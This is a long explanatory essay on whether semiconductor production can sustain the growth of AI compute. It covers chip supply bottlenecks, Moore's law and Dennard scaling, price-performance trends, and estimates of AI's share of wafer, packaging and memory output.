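# Can chip production keep supplying AI compute? Moore's law, AI's share of output and the saturation of demand

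## What AI compute is made of and how its growth is measured

AI compute is the calculating capacity of the chips that train and run AI models. Training is the long calculation that produces a model, and inference is the much shorter calculation that produces each answer. Both consist mostly of multiplications and additions, which specialised processors perform in parallel. The compute available to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, has grown several-fold a year in the 2020s. It grew because chips improved, factories made more of them, a larger share of them went to AI, and a few developers obtained a larger share of those AI chips. How long the growth can last depends on how much further each of these four factors can increase.

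### From wafer to data centre

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most AI chips, and Nvidia's chips made up over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Epoch AI is a research group that produces much of the public data on this subject. Most designers own no chip factory, and nearly all send their designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to be made. US export controls cut Huawei off from TSMC, so it relies on a separate manufacturing chain.

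TSMC prints the circuits onto wafers, silicon discs 12 inches across. Each wafer yields dozens of AI dies, the small rectangles that do the calculating. A process node is a generation of this technology. TSMC makes today's leading AI chips on its N5 node and the newer N3, which fits more transistors into each square millimetre. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity at such advanced nodes, and that a finished wafer sells for roughly $17,500 on N5 and $20,000 on N3. Printing the finest patterns requires an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, or EUV tool, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

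A logic die needs data delivered quickly to be useful for AI, so every AI chip also carries high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of ordinary memory chips stacked vertically beside the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. Memory has become the most expensive component. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that memory's share of component cost rose from about half at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds at the end of 2025.

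Advanced packaging joins the two. In TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), the logic die and the memory stacks sit side by side on a thin silicon layer of wiring, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. This step cannot start until the memory is available, so a shortage of HBM can leave finished logic dies unused. The scarcest of the three inputs limits output. Epoch AI identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory after that. It estimates that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers took over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM but only about 12% of its advanced logic.

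Finished chips go into servers, which go into racks. A standard Nvidia rack holds 72 processors and draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as one in an ordinary data centre, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The data centre provides the building, cooling and power supply. Each stage has its own lead time, the delay between deciding to add capacity and being able to use it. For a site the size of OpenAI's in Abilene, Texas, construction alone takes around two years.

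### Operations, chips and stocks

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers that can have fractional parts, and the total number of FLOP measures the work done in a training run. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip performs per second. This rate depends on precision, the number of bits used to represent each number. Halving the bits roughly doubles the rate. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and nearly twice that on 8-bit ones.

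Analysts convert different chips to H100-equivalents so that they can add them up. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak 8-bit rate by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion FLOP/s. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, multiplies a chip's rate by the number of bits, which gives the H100 a score of about 15,800. The two measures agree, since 1,979 times 8 is 15,832.

H100-equivalents count peak arithmetic but ignore memory speed and the links between chips, which matter a great deal for inference. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a November 2026 finding that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. The unit is a fair measure for training, but it has lately underestimated growth in capacity for running agents.

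The flow of AI chips is the number made in a year, and the stock is the number installed and working. When growth is fast, a large share of the chips sold are not yet running. Epoch AI estimates that chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 but that only about 16 million were running, assuming a chip takes three months to go from sale to operation. It also reports that the flow, measured as the capacity added each quarter, has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023.

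### Why the industry counts in gigawatts

Developers often describe their capacity in gigawatts of electricity, because available power limits where a large site can be built and a site's power supply stays the same when its chips are replaced. OpenAI reported total capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and about 1.9 at the end of 2025.

Converting such a figure into FLOP/s requires details that the announcement usually omits, including the mix of chips and whether the gigawatts cover only the computing equipment (IT power) or the whole facility. Epoch AI estimates that the whole facility uses 20 to 50% more power than the computing equipment alone. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts IT power at 1,453 watts for each H100, including its part of the server and network, and 2,090 watts for each of Nvidia's newer GB200 processors, which count as 2.53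 H100-equivalents. One megawatt of IT power therefore powers about 690 H100-equivalents if the chips are H100s, or about 1,210 if they are GB200s. For the mix that OpenAI probably had at the end of 2025, the figure is about 945.

This method converts OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts into 1.74 million H100-equivalents (90% interval: 1.25 to 2.19 million), or about 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s at 8 bits. The range is wide even though OpenAI published its own power figure, and the conversion is less certain for companies that have not published theirs.

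Gigawatt figures can mislead in two other ways. They are rated maximums, and Epoch AI finds that average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of capacity. Epoch AI also finds that the energy efficiency of leading chips improves by roughly 40% a year, so a gigawatt of new chips provides about twice the compute of a gigawatt installed two years earlier.

### Two ways to write the same quantity

In 2025 Vladimir Nesov posted *Slowdown After 2028* on LessWrong, an online forum, with a forecast that compute growth will drop sharply once spending stops rising. Nesov reckoned from money:

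training compute (FLOP) = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar

A commenter who posts as romeo proposed reckoning from the factory:

training compute (FLOP) = FLOP/s per mm² of silicon × mm² of AI chips produced × share used in the training run × training time in seconds

A system of 100,000 H100s, the size Nesov gives for the leading training runs of 2024, illustrates both. Dean's figures imply a die of about 814 mm², so the chip delivers about 1.2 × 10¹² FLOP/s per mm² at 16 bits. Dean puts AI chip output in 2024 at the area of 5.5 million H100s, about 4.5 × 10⁹ mm², of which this system takes 1.8%. Multiplying the speed per mm², the total area and the system's share gives 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Nesov assumes three and a half months of training, or 9.2 million seconds, at 40% of peak speed, which gives 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The supply formula strictly needs that 40% as an extra factor, but it doesn't affect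 growth rates as long as it stays constant.

The total can also be calculated from cost. The system cost about $4.5 billion, or $45,000 per chip with everything included. With the same training time and the same 40%, a dollar buys about 8.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, so $4.5 billion again buys 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This calculation charges the whole purchase to one training run, though the owner will use the machines for years afterwards.

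The two accounts match because price cancels out. Dollars spent equal the silicon area used times its price per mm², and FLOP per dollar equals FLOP per mm² divided by that same price, so their product is silicon area times FLOP per mm². The accounts therefore differ in whether they include price. If Nvidia halved its profit margin, spending on a given system would fall and FLOP per dollar would rise, but no additional chips would exist. Such shifts could be large, because Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers' components cost only about $52 billion in 2025, while Dean projected $400 billion of spending on AI data centres that year.

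Nesov was not persuaded by the factory view, replying that total wafer supply doesn't affect the size of a training system when cost is the limit. That seems right for a developer that has run out of money, but wrong for one that cannot find chips to buy. Both formulas are always true, but which one contains the limiting factor varies.

### A growth rate taken apart

To estimate annual growth for the three years from 2025, romeo multiplied three yearly growth factors: 1.35 for chip efficiency, 1.65 for AI chip production and 1.5 for the share used in one run. The result is growth of about 3.3 times a year.

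Dean gives the same three rates and explains them. The 1.35 continues a historical trend and fits Nvidia's product plans: from the H100 to the Rubin chip, Dean expected performance to rise 6 times and die area 2.4 times, so performance per mm² would rise 2.5 times over three years. Romeo attributes most of this to denser transistors (about 1.25 a year) and the rest to better design (about 1.1). The 1.65 is based on packaging and memory capacity doubling every year, less a deduction because each generation is harder to make. The 1.5 reflects a leading company's share of the world's AI compute rising from about 5% at the end of 2024 to between 15 and 20% three years later.

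Nesov's dollars lead to nearly the same place. Between the 2024 system and the one planned for Abilene in 2026, cost rises 2.35 times a year and price-performance, meaning computing capacity per inflation-adjusted dollar, about 1.42 times. That also makes 3.3. (The 3.55 that Nesov quotes is an average from 2022.)

The weak point in romeo's version is its use of 1.5 for a single training run. In Dean's forecast, that number covers all the compute the leading company uses, and Dean expects the company to shift compute from training runs to automated research. If it does, the largest run will grow more slowly than 3.3 times a year, even if every other number is correct.

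AI chip production is total chip output multiplied by AI's share of it. Dean expected TSMC's N5 and N3 lines to expand by about 15% a year. At that rate, AI's share of those wafers must grow about 1.43 times a year for its use of them to grow 1.65 times a year.

| Factor | Growth per year in the example | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP/s per mm² | 1.35 | none fixed |
| Total advanced wafer output | 1.15 | none fixed |
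| AI share of that output | 1.43 | 1 |
| Leading company's share of AI compute | 1.5 | 1 |
| Training time | 1 (constant) | none fixed |

"None fixed" means that there is no arithmetic ceiling, though physics, machines and money may still limit growth. Neither share can exceed 100%, however, and together the two shares contribute a factor of about 2.15 a year, against 1.55 from better chips and more wafers. Measured in logarithms, nearly two-thirds of the growth in this example comes from the shares.

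The split depends on the kind of production. AI already uses more than 90% of CoWoS and HBM output, so the 1.65 there has to come almost entirely from new capacity. Any figure for AI's share of chip production is therefore incomplete without the kind of production it covers.

### Two meanings of saturation

AI's share of a type of production saturates when AI takes nearly all the suitable output. After that, AI's use of the output can grow only as fast as the total. Compute keeps growing because the chips on each wafer still improve. In the example above, if the leading company's share had also reached its limit, compute growth would fall from 3.3 to about 1.55 times a year.

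Demand saturates when buyers stop increasing their spending on AI chips. This can happen while AI's share of advanced wafers is still small and factories have room to make more. AI compute then grows only as fast as price-performance improves, which Nesov takes to be about 1.4 times a year.

The resulting growth rates are so close that a slowdown in compute growth would not by itself reveal its cause. Prices are more informative. When AI has taken up the available supply of a component and buyers still want more, they bid up its price, as they did for memory in 2025, when AI demand also raised prices for makers of phones, cars and game consoles. When demand levels off, suppliers have spare capacity and their margins come under pressure.

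## The long-run record of transistor density and computing per dollar

After either kind of saturation, most of the remaining growth in compute has to come from better chips. People usually call this improvement Moore's law, a name that now covers four claims: the number of transistors on a chip keeps doubling, the number in each square millimetre keeps doubling, each transistor keeps getting cheaper, and a dollar keeps buying more computing. These trends moved together for decades but no longer do. Density matters most when factory capacity limits supply, and computing per dollar matters most when the limit is money.

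### What Moore claimed

Gordon Moore was head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor when he published *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* in 1965. The article was mainly about cost. At any time, some number of components per chip gives the lowest cost per component, because with fewer the cost of the package is spread over too few components, and with more, defects ruin too many chips. Moore observed that this lowest-cost number had roughly doubled every year, and he extrapolated the trend for ten years, from about 60 components to 65,000.

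In 1975 Moore, by then at Intel, attributed the growth in components per chip to larger chips, finer features and layouts that wasted less space. Little wasted space was left to remove, so he expected the doubling time to lengthen to two years from about 1980. Most people quote this two-year version, often without the condition about cost.

Nvidia's recent chips show that growth in transistor counts depends on whether it is measured per processor or per die. The H100 of 2022 has 80 billion transistors and the Blackwell processor of 2024 has 208 billion, a 2.6-fold rise that is faster than Moore's two-year doubling. But Blackwell consists of two dies, each about as large as the H100's, so the number per die rose only 1.3-fold.

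### Dennard scaling and its end

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why smaller transistors were also faster and ran no hotter. The heat that a chip gives off depends on four quantities:

power per mm² = transistors per mm² × capacitance × voltage² × switching frequency

If engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, by a factor of k, the number of transistors per mm² rises by a factor of k². Each transistor's capacitance falls by a factor of k and its voltage squared by k², but it can switch k times as fast, so it uses 1/k² as much power. Power per mm² therefore stays the same. With k at 1.4, a chip of the same size holds twice as many transistors, each 1.4 times as fast, and gives off no more heat.

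This stopped around 2006, according to *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)*. The obstacle was voltage. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and lowering its threshold voltage by 60 to 100 millivolts increases the leak about tenfold. Once supply voltages had fallen to around one volt, further cuts increased leakage by more energy than they saved. According to *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026), the energy of each switch now falls only because capacitance does. At constant voltage and speed, the same shrink by 1.4 produces 1.4 times as much heat per mm².

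*The Transistor Cliff*, Constantin's 2023 article on what the end of Moore's law would mean for AI, reports that clock speeds have been flat since 2004. Designers used the extra transistors to do more operations at once. The shift to parallel work hurt AI less than ordinary software, because large matrix multiplications are easy to split into parts that run simultaneously.

### Density is growing more slowly

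In the 2025 discussion of Nesov's post, romeo put growth in transistor density at about 1.25 times a year. The density gains between TSMC's nodes, listed below, provide a check on that estimate. TSMC published the logic density figures for most of these steps, including the one from N5 to N3E, an improved version of N3. *Defying Moore*, a study in *Communications of the ACM*, provides the area estimates used for the step from N7 to N5. The annual rates are calculated from the dates when each node entered volume production. Tom's Hardware reported that N2 did so in the fourth quarter of 2025.

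| Step | Volume production | Gain in logic density | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| N16 to N7 | 2015 to 2018 | 3.0 | 1.44 |
| N7 to N5 | 2018 to 2020 | 1.8 | 1.35 |
| N5 to N3E | 2020 to 2023 | 1.6 | 1.17 |
| N3E to N2 | 2023 to late 2025 | 1.2 | 1.08 |
| N2 to A14 | late 2025 to 2028 (planned) | just over 1.2 | about 1.07 |

From N7 to N3E, density rose about 2.9 times in five years, or 1.24 times a year, which matches romeo's figure. From N3E to A14, it should rise about 1.44 times in five years, or 1.08 times a year. Romeo expected growth to slow to an average of between 1.1 and 1.2 times a year through 2045, but TSMC's planned rate is already a little below that. The step after A14 is no larger, as TSMC (2026) announced that A13, due in 2029, will shrink an A14 design's area by 6%.

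Whole chips shrink less than their logic. TSMC quotes a second density figure for a chip that is 50% logic, 30% SRAM (the fast memory on the processor die) and 20% analog circuits. AnandTech's *TSMC Unveils N2 Process Node* lists this figure as rising by a factor of only about 1.3 from N5 to N3E. The two figures together imply that the half of the chip that isn't logic shrank by less than a tenth. The SRAM cell did not shrink at all in that step. N2 then raised whole-chip density by a modest factor of 1.15.

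AI chips trail the newest node, so they can still gain density by moving to it. Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell both use versions of N5. Moving from N5 to N2 would give about 1.9 times the logic density, regardless of progress on later nodes.

### Arithmetic per square millimetre

Romeo's figure of 1.35x annual growth in FLOP/s per mm² is close to the average for Nvidia's chips from 2020 to 2024, though the gains were uneven. The 2020 A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and the H100 performs about 3.2 times as many on a die of about the same size. A GB200 processor counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents but uses two dies, so each die delivers only 1.26 times the performance of an H100. Together, the two steps amount to growth of about 1.4x a year over the four years.

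Continuing at 1.35 will be harder. If density grows at only 1.08 a year, better design has to contribute 1.25 instead of romeo's 1.1.

### Cost per transistor

Sources disagree about whether transistors are still getting cheaper. Constantin, using figures from the consultancy International Business Strategies, says the cost per transistor stopped falling at the 28nm node in 2011. *Defying Moore* estimates that it halved between 12nm and 3nm, with nearly all of the fall coming by 5nm. Relative to 12nm, the estimated cost is 0.62 at 7nm, 0.52 at 5nm and 0.50 at 3nm.

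Those last two numbers are hard to reconcile with the same study's wafer prices and areas, which imply a fall of about 21% from 5nm to 3nm when multiplied. At Epoch AI's prices, an N3 wafer costs about 14% more than an N5 wafer. It holds about 1.3 times as many transistors for a mixed chip design, so each transistor costs about 12% less. That is roughly 4% a year over the three years between the nodes, ignoring any difference in the number of defective chips. Transistors are probably still getting cheaper, but much more slowly than in Moore's time.

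### Computing per dollar

Computing can get cheaper even when transistors don't, if each transistor does more useful arithmetic or the seller takes less profit. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar spent on AI chips has grown 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36 to 66%. For each quarter, it divides the total performance of all the AI chips sold by the total spent on them in constant 2025 dollars. It measures performance as peak rate times number of bits, as Dean does.

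The growth was uneven. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then nearly doubled each year as Blackwell chips replaced the H100. The 49% figure comes from a line fitted through all twelve quarters. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives 40% a year, the rate Nesov assumed in the slowdown forecast.

Multiplying by the number of bits should remove the effect of switching to lower precision, but it doesn't for Nvidia's B300. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) lists the chip at 14,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers and 4,500 trillion on 8-bit ones. The 4-bit rate is 3.1 times the 8-bit rate, whereas halving the bits normally only doubles the rate. The related GB300 accounted for over half of all spending in the last quarter of 2025, and Epoch AI's score for it appears to use the 4-bit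 rate. At 8 bits, the GB300 would offer about 1.5 times the H100's performance per dollar instead of 2.33 times, and growth between the first and last quarters would fall to a factor of about 1.3 a year. The 4-bit rate is real and useful for inference, but designers can't get many more gains by favouring 4-bit arithmetic in this way.

Longer records give similar rates. Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted exponential trends to Nvidia's data-centre chips from 2007 to 2025 and found that 16-bit performance per dollar grew 40.8% a year at launch prices, unadjusted for inflation. Adjusting for inflation would raise the rate to about 44%. Epoch AI reports that performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or grown 32% a year. Estimates depend a good deal on the chips and period chosen. An older one, listed in Epoch AI's study of price-performance, has a doubling time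 of 4.4 years, or 17% a year.

Price-performance series usually leave out running costs. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), for instance, counts the purchase price but not electricity, cooling or infrastructure. Epoch AI finds that compute per watt has improved at roughly the same rate as compute per dollar, so the omission has made little difference to the trend so far.

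Romeo's 1.4 is therefore a reasonable central figure, with 1.3 to 1.5 as a fair range, but it applies only to arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth (how fast a chip can fetch data from memory) per dollar grew just 7.8% a year, a rate at which it takes over nine years to double. When a model generates text one token at a time, fetching data often takes longer than calculating, so the cost of inference need not fall as fast as the cost of arithmetic.

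### What carried AI chips beyond density

The gain from lower precision is the easiest to measure. Common number formats for AI have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and going from 32 to 4 raises a chip's computing rate about eightfold. Epoch AI judges that chip designers had taken most of the easy gains by 2025. Going from 4 bits to 1 would allow only two more halvings, and few models could use a 1-bit format for everything.

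Specialised circuits brought another large jump. In 2017 Nvidia added tensor cores, which multiply small matrices directly. A first-generation tensor core did 64 multiplications and additions per clock cycle, compared with one for an ordinary core. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that tensor cores, together with the hardware for 16-bit numbers added a year earlier, raised 16-bit performance by about an order of magnitude.

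Much of the disagreement about the speed of progress comes from how analysts treat that jump. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, puts growth in 16-bit performance at 36% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues get 62%, because they include tensor cores in the same trend and study only Nvidia's data-centre chips. The higher figure describes the gains buyers received, but it is a poor guide to future growth because a designer can move matrix arithmetic onto dedicated circuits only once. Later tensor cores also improve performance by handling larger matrices and more number formats, but the gains are smaller.

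Nvidia made some of the room for AI circuits by cutting back the hardware for 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need and AI does not. It has cut so much that AMD's best chip of 2025 is about 63 times as fast at this arithmetic, and little is left to remove. Nvidia's chips can also double their peak rate by skipping zeros when at least two of every four values are zero. This gain, too, is available only once, and only for models that tolerate that many zeros.

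Packages can keep growing for longer. A lithography machine can print only about 830 mm² at once, an area known as the reticle limit, so designers now join several dies in one package. TSMC's largest packages have 5.5 times the reticle area, and the company plans a 14-reticle version for 2028 with about ten large compute dies and 20 stacks of HBM. Each package will be much more powerful but will also use more wafers. When wafers or memory are scarce, larger packages help only by shortening connections, which reduces the time and energy spent moving data.

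### How much a smaller transistor helps AI

*Defying Moore* isolates the contribution of the node itself. Its model divides the running time of a program into three parts, limited by calculation, by memory bandwidth and by delays that neither would fix (latency). The overall speedup is then:

speedup = 1 / (bandwidth share / bandwidth speedup + calculation share / calculation speedup + latency share / latency speedup)

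Moving from 12nm to 3nm fits 6.7 times as much arithmetic circuitry into the same area and runs it about 2.2 times as fast, so calculation speeds up 14.5 times. Memory bandwidth does not change, because it depends on the memory chips, not the processor's node. The study treats 64% of a language model's running time as calculation, 26% as bandwidth and 10% as latency. If latency improves with the square root of the 6.7-fold gain in effective area, or about 2.6 times, these fall to 4.4%, 26% and 3.9% of the original running time. The total is 34.3% of the original, a speedup of 2.9 times.

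Three doublings would have given an eightfold speedup. The same model gives a speedup of only 1.45 times from 7nm to 3nm. Most of the remaining time is spent waiting for memory, so even infinitely fast arithmetic and no latency could not raise the speedup above 3.8 times.

The model predicted that Nvidia's A100 would run a language model 2.3 times as fast as the older V100, fairly close to the measured 2.1 times. It was less accurate for a recommendation system, predicting 1.8 times against a measured 1.2. The larger qualification is that the 2.9 figure assumes fixed memory bandwidth, whereas Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that bandwidth has risen about 23% a year across Nvidia's data-centre chips. The figure therefore measures the gain from finer transistors without better memory. A program that spends more than 64% of its time calculating would gain more.

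The study also simulated a specialised design called Galileo on the 12nm node. One version matched the A100's peak arithmetic speed on a die 40% smaller, and ran training 2.2 times as fast because it kept more of its circuits in use. Against the H100, the speedup in training was only 1.1 times. Better design can evidently make up for being a node or two behind, but nobody has built Galileo, and a new architecture would also need software that can compete with Nvidia's.

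### Physical limits

Wires gain less from shrinking than transistors do. Halving a wire's width and height quarters its cross-section, which quadruples the resistance of each micrometre. A short wire whose length also shrinks gets no faster, and one that still crosses the whole chip gets slower. To ease this, TSMC's A16 node moves the power wiring to the back of the wafer, which frees space on the front for signal wires and raises chip density to as much as 1.10 times that of N2P, a refined N2. Chipmakers can make this move only once. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* reports that A16 has slipped from 2026 to 2027.

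Energy sets another limit. *Predictive first-principles simulations* estimates that the logic for one digital multiplication and addition uses 0.1 to 5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). An H100 draws 1,453 watts, including its share of the server and network, and performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so each operation uses roughly 1.5 picojoules. New nodes reduce the energy per operation slowly. N2 uses 25 to 30% less power than N3E at the same speed, and TSMC promises that A14 will use up to 30% less than N2. These steps improve energy efficiency by about 12 to 16% a year. AI chips have improved by 40% a year, so better design has to supply the difference.

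Transistors can still shrink, because they are larger than the names of the nodes suggest. The features of a "2nm" transistor are far larger than two nanometres, and *Semiconductors will see an end of history* puts the whole device at about 45 nanometres. Constantin cites an estimate that silicon transistors become unreliable when the gate, the part that switches the current, is shorter than 4 to 5 nanometres, because random heat can then flip them. Constantin expected the industry to reach that point by 2030, and to reach the limits of printing with light at about the same time. TSMC's roadmap to 2029 doesn't contradict this, since its later steps are small.

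### Rising costs and research effort

Moore credited a second law to Arthur Rock, an early investor in Intel. Under Rock's law, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. A leading factory now costs well over $10 billion. While density doubled every two years, chipmakers could afford this because the factory cost per transistor still fell by about 16% a year. If density grows 8% a year and the cost of a factory keeps rising 19% a year, the factory cost per transistor rises by about 10% a year, unless each factory makes more wafers or stays in use longer.

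Sustaining the growth of chip density has also required more research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues, 2020) measured research effort by dividing the research spending of chip and equipment companies by the wages of skilled workers. Density had grown about 35% a year since the early 1970s, but the effort needed to sustain that rate had risen 18-fold. Each researcher's contribution to the growth rate therefore fell by about 7% a year, or by half every ten years.

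### Would flat spending stop Moore's law?

A participant in the discussion with Nesov concluded from this that if progress requires ever more research, and chip sales pay for that research, then flat spending on chips means flat research budgets and almost no further gains in efficiency. A plateau in AI spending would then slow compute growth both by ending the growth in purchases and by nearly ending the improvement in what each dollar buys.

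Bloom and colleagues' numbers suggest that density growth would slow but not stop if research effort stopped rising. Growth that starts at 8% a year would drop to about 4% after ten years if research productivity kept falling 7% a year regardless of how much density improved. But productivity may fall only as researchers use up the easier improvements. In the historical data, it fell by about 0.2% for each 1% gain in density, and at that rate density would still be growing almost 7% a year after ten years.

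Both calculations may be too optimistic. A flat budget in dollars buys less research every year as wages rise. Nodes are also indivisible, so a company that can afford 80% of the next factory does not get 80% of the gain.

AI accounted for only about 12% of advanced logic output in 2025, so sales of phones, computers and other products still funded most of the investment in new nodes. If AI spending had plateaued at that level, TSMC would have kept most of its revenue from advanced wafers. A plateau would have a larger effect on advanced packaging and HBM, where AI accounts for over 90% of output, and its effect on logic will grow as AI's share there rises.

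Nesov replied that if chip sales strongly drove progress, the AI boom should speed it up. Quarterly spending on AI chips rose about 16-fold between early 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's data, while TSMC's announced density gains got smaller. This is weak evidence against a strong link so far, because a node takes many years to develop and engineers began work on A14 well before most of the money arrived. If the nodes of the early 2030s bring no acceleration either, the link between sales and progress will look much weaker.

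### Earlier predictions of the end

The usual reply to all these limits is that people have wrongly predicted the end of Moore's law for decades. In the 1980s many engineers doubted that manufacturers could use light to print features much smaller than a micrometre, and they now print features dozens of times smaller. More recently, one scenario in Constantin's article assumed that ordinary memory bandwidth would limit AI training, so that compute could grow only threefold by 2030 and a model like GPT-5 might not arrive until 2040. OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Constantin had listed HBM and more efficient algorithms as possible ways around the problem, and developers used both.

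Confident extrapolations have also failed. After clock speeds had risen for decades, Intel predicted that its Pentium 4 design would reach 10 gigahertz, but it never reached 4. Dennard scaling ended at about the same time, and the fall in cost per transistor has since slowed to a few per cent a year. Computing per dollar has outlasted these trends partly because it is the broadest measure, which finer nodes, new number formats and lower profit margins can all improve.

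Extrapolating growth in compute per dollar is safer over a few years than over twenty. TSMC's N3 and N2 processes are in production, A14 and larger packages are scheduled, and Nvidia's margins leave room for lower prices, so growth of 1.3 to 1.5 times a year to 2030 doesn't depend on an unknown invention. Over five years, growth of 1.3 times a year multiplies compute per dollar by 3.7, and growth of 1.5 times a year multiplies it by 7.6. Romeo's projection of 1.4 times a year through 2045 relies on growth of 1.25 times a year in FLOP/s per mm², a one-time fourfold gain as Nvidia's margin shrinks, and about 5% a year from cheaper manufacturing. Only the gain from the margin has a clear source, and Nesov pointed out that the margin is just a quarter of the cost of a data centre, which is too little to make the whole data centre four times cheaper.

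Nesov defended the long-run trend as a starting point from which to adjust, because nobody in earlier decades could have named the inventions that kept it going. *Semiconductors will see an end of history* argues that progress must eventually stop but allows for another 25 years or more of innovation. But the record cannot show how fast chips would improve if spending stayed flat, because the industry's revenue has grown in every decade since Moore made his prediction.

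## Estimates of AI's share of the world's chip production

Manufacturers can also supply more AI chips without better technology or higher total output, by making fewer chips of other kinds. How long they can keep doing this depends on the share of production AI already has, and the two most detailed estimates of that share are far apart. Epoch AI estimates that AI's share of advanced logic wafers was about 12% in 2025. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) puts AI's share of wafers at a single TSMC node, N3, at just under 60% in 2026 and 86% in 2027, using figures from SemiAnalysis, a company that sells semiconductor research.

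### From chip sales to wafers

Chip designers don't publish how many wafers they use, so Epoch AI works backwards from sales. For each quarter of 2024 and 2025 it estimates how many AI chips of each type Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon sold or installed, mainly from revenue and average prices. Epoch AI then converts chips into wafers:

logic wafers = chips ÷ (chips per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

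Yield is the fraction of dies or packages that work. Die yields at advanced nodes range from 50 to 85% and fall as dies get larger, while the mature version of CoWoS has a yield of 95 to 99%. The formula includes packaging yield because a failed package wastes the good dies inside it. If a wafer holds 60 dies, 70% of them work and 97% of those survive packaging, then a million single-die chips take about 24,500 wafers, and a million two-die chips take twice as many. The calculation for packaging is similar. Epoch AI measures HBM in dollars instead, multiplying each chip's memory by an estimated price per gigabyte, because suppliers describe the size of that market in dollars.

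Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes a chip's logic die ten weeks before the chip is sold, and that the memory and packaging are finished eight weeks before. It therefore assigns 77% of the logic in a quarter's chips, and two-thirds of the memory and packaging, to the previous quarter. Because capacity was growing fast, comparing the chips sold in a quarter with that same quarter's CoWoS capacity would make AI's share look too small.

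Unsold chips also use production capacity. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026. Epoch AI attributes 70 to 80% of that to AI processors and uses manufacturing cost to convert the value into a number of chips. It also adds back chips that could not be sold because of export controls. Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of H20s, a model designed for China, which equals 600,000 to 700,000 chips at Epoch AI's estimated cost. Independent reports gave the same range, which is a useful check on the cost estimates. Google's and Amazon's partners hold their unfinished chips, so for these two companies Epoch AI extrapolates from production trends and, in Google's case, from the revenue forecast of its partner Broadcom.

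The total supply of each component needs its own estimate. TSMC publishes revenue by node, and its N3 revenue in the last quarter of 2025 was $8.01 billion, or about 400,000 wafers at $20,000 each. Dividing by TSMC's 90% share of advanced capacity gives about 445,000 wafers worldwide. For CoWoS, Epoch AI interpolates linearly between analysts' year-end figures of 35,000–40,000 wafers a month for 2024 and 65,000–75,000 for 2025. For HBM, it uses Micron's estimates of the whole market, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

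Nearly all these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI gives each a range and runs the calculation 10,000 times, drawing values at random from the ranges. It reports the median and the interval that contains 90% of the results.

### How solid the 2025 figures are

Epoch AI's headline estimates of AI's share of production are over 90% for both CoWoS and HBM, and 12% for logic. Its fuller method gives slightly lower shares of 87% for CoWoS, 90% for HBM and 10% for logic. Logic here means wafers at 3 to 5 nanometres, TSMC's N3 and N5 families.

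For logic, the two versions' estimates of AI's share seem to differ mostly because they use different totals for wafer output. The headline version assumes a 16-week lag, so it compares 2025's chips with output from roughly September 2024 to August 2025, which was between 3.2 and 3.5 million wafers. The quarterly figures in the fuller version add up to 3.8 million wafers for calendar 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers spent $7 billion on logic wafers that year, which would buy about 400,000 wafers, or 12% of the smaller total and 10% of the larger.

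The number of chips is probably the weakest input. Companies report revenue for whole divisions, so Epoch AI has to guess the split between chip models, and the guess is poor when a designer is switching generations. The contents of inventories are also uncertain. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the raw materials Nvidia holds for AI processors is HBM, with a range of 30 to 70%, and its high HBM share for the end of 2025 depends partly on this assumption. In about 5% of the simulations, the four designers used more HBM in 2025 than the world produced, which is impossible, though this almost never happened for CoWoS. Epoch AI considers its annual totals more reliable than its estimates for any single quarter.

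Other analysts' estimates are mostly close to Epoch AI's. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, and JP Morgan estimates 192,000. For Google in 2025, their estimates are 81,000 and 96,000, though JP Morgan's may include other Broadcom customers. This agreement is reassuring, but the estimates are not fully independent, because TSMC does not disclose its packaging capacity and all analysts have to rely on reports from the supply chain.

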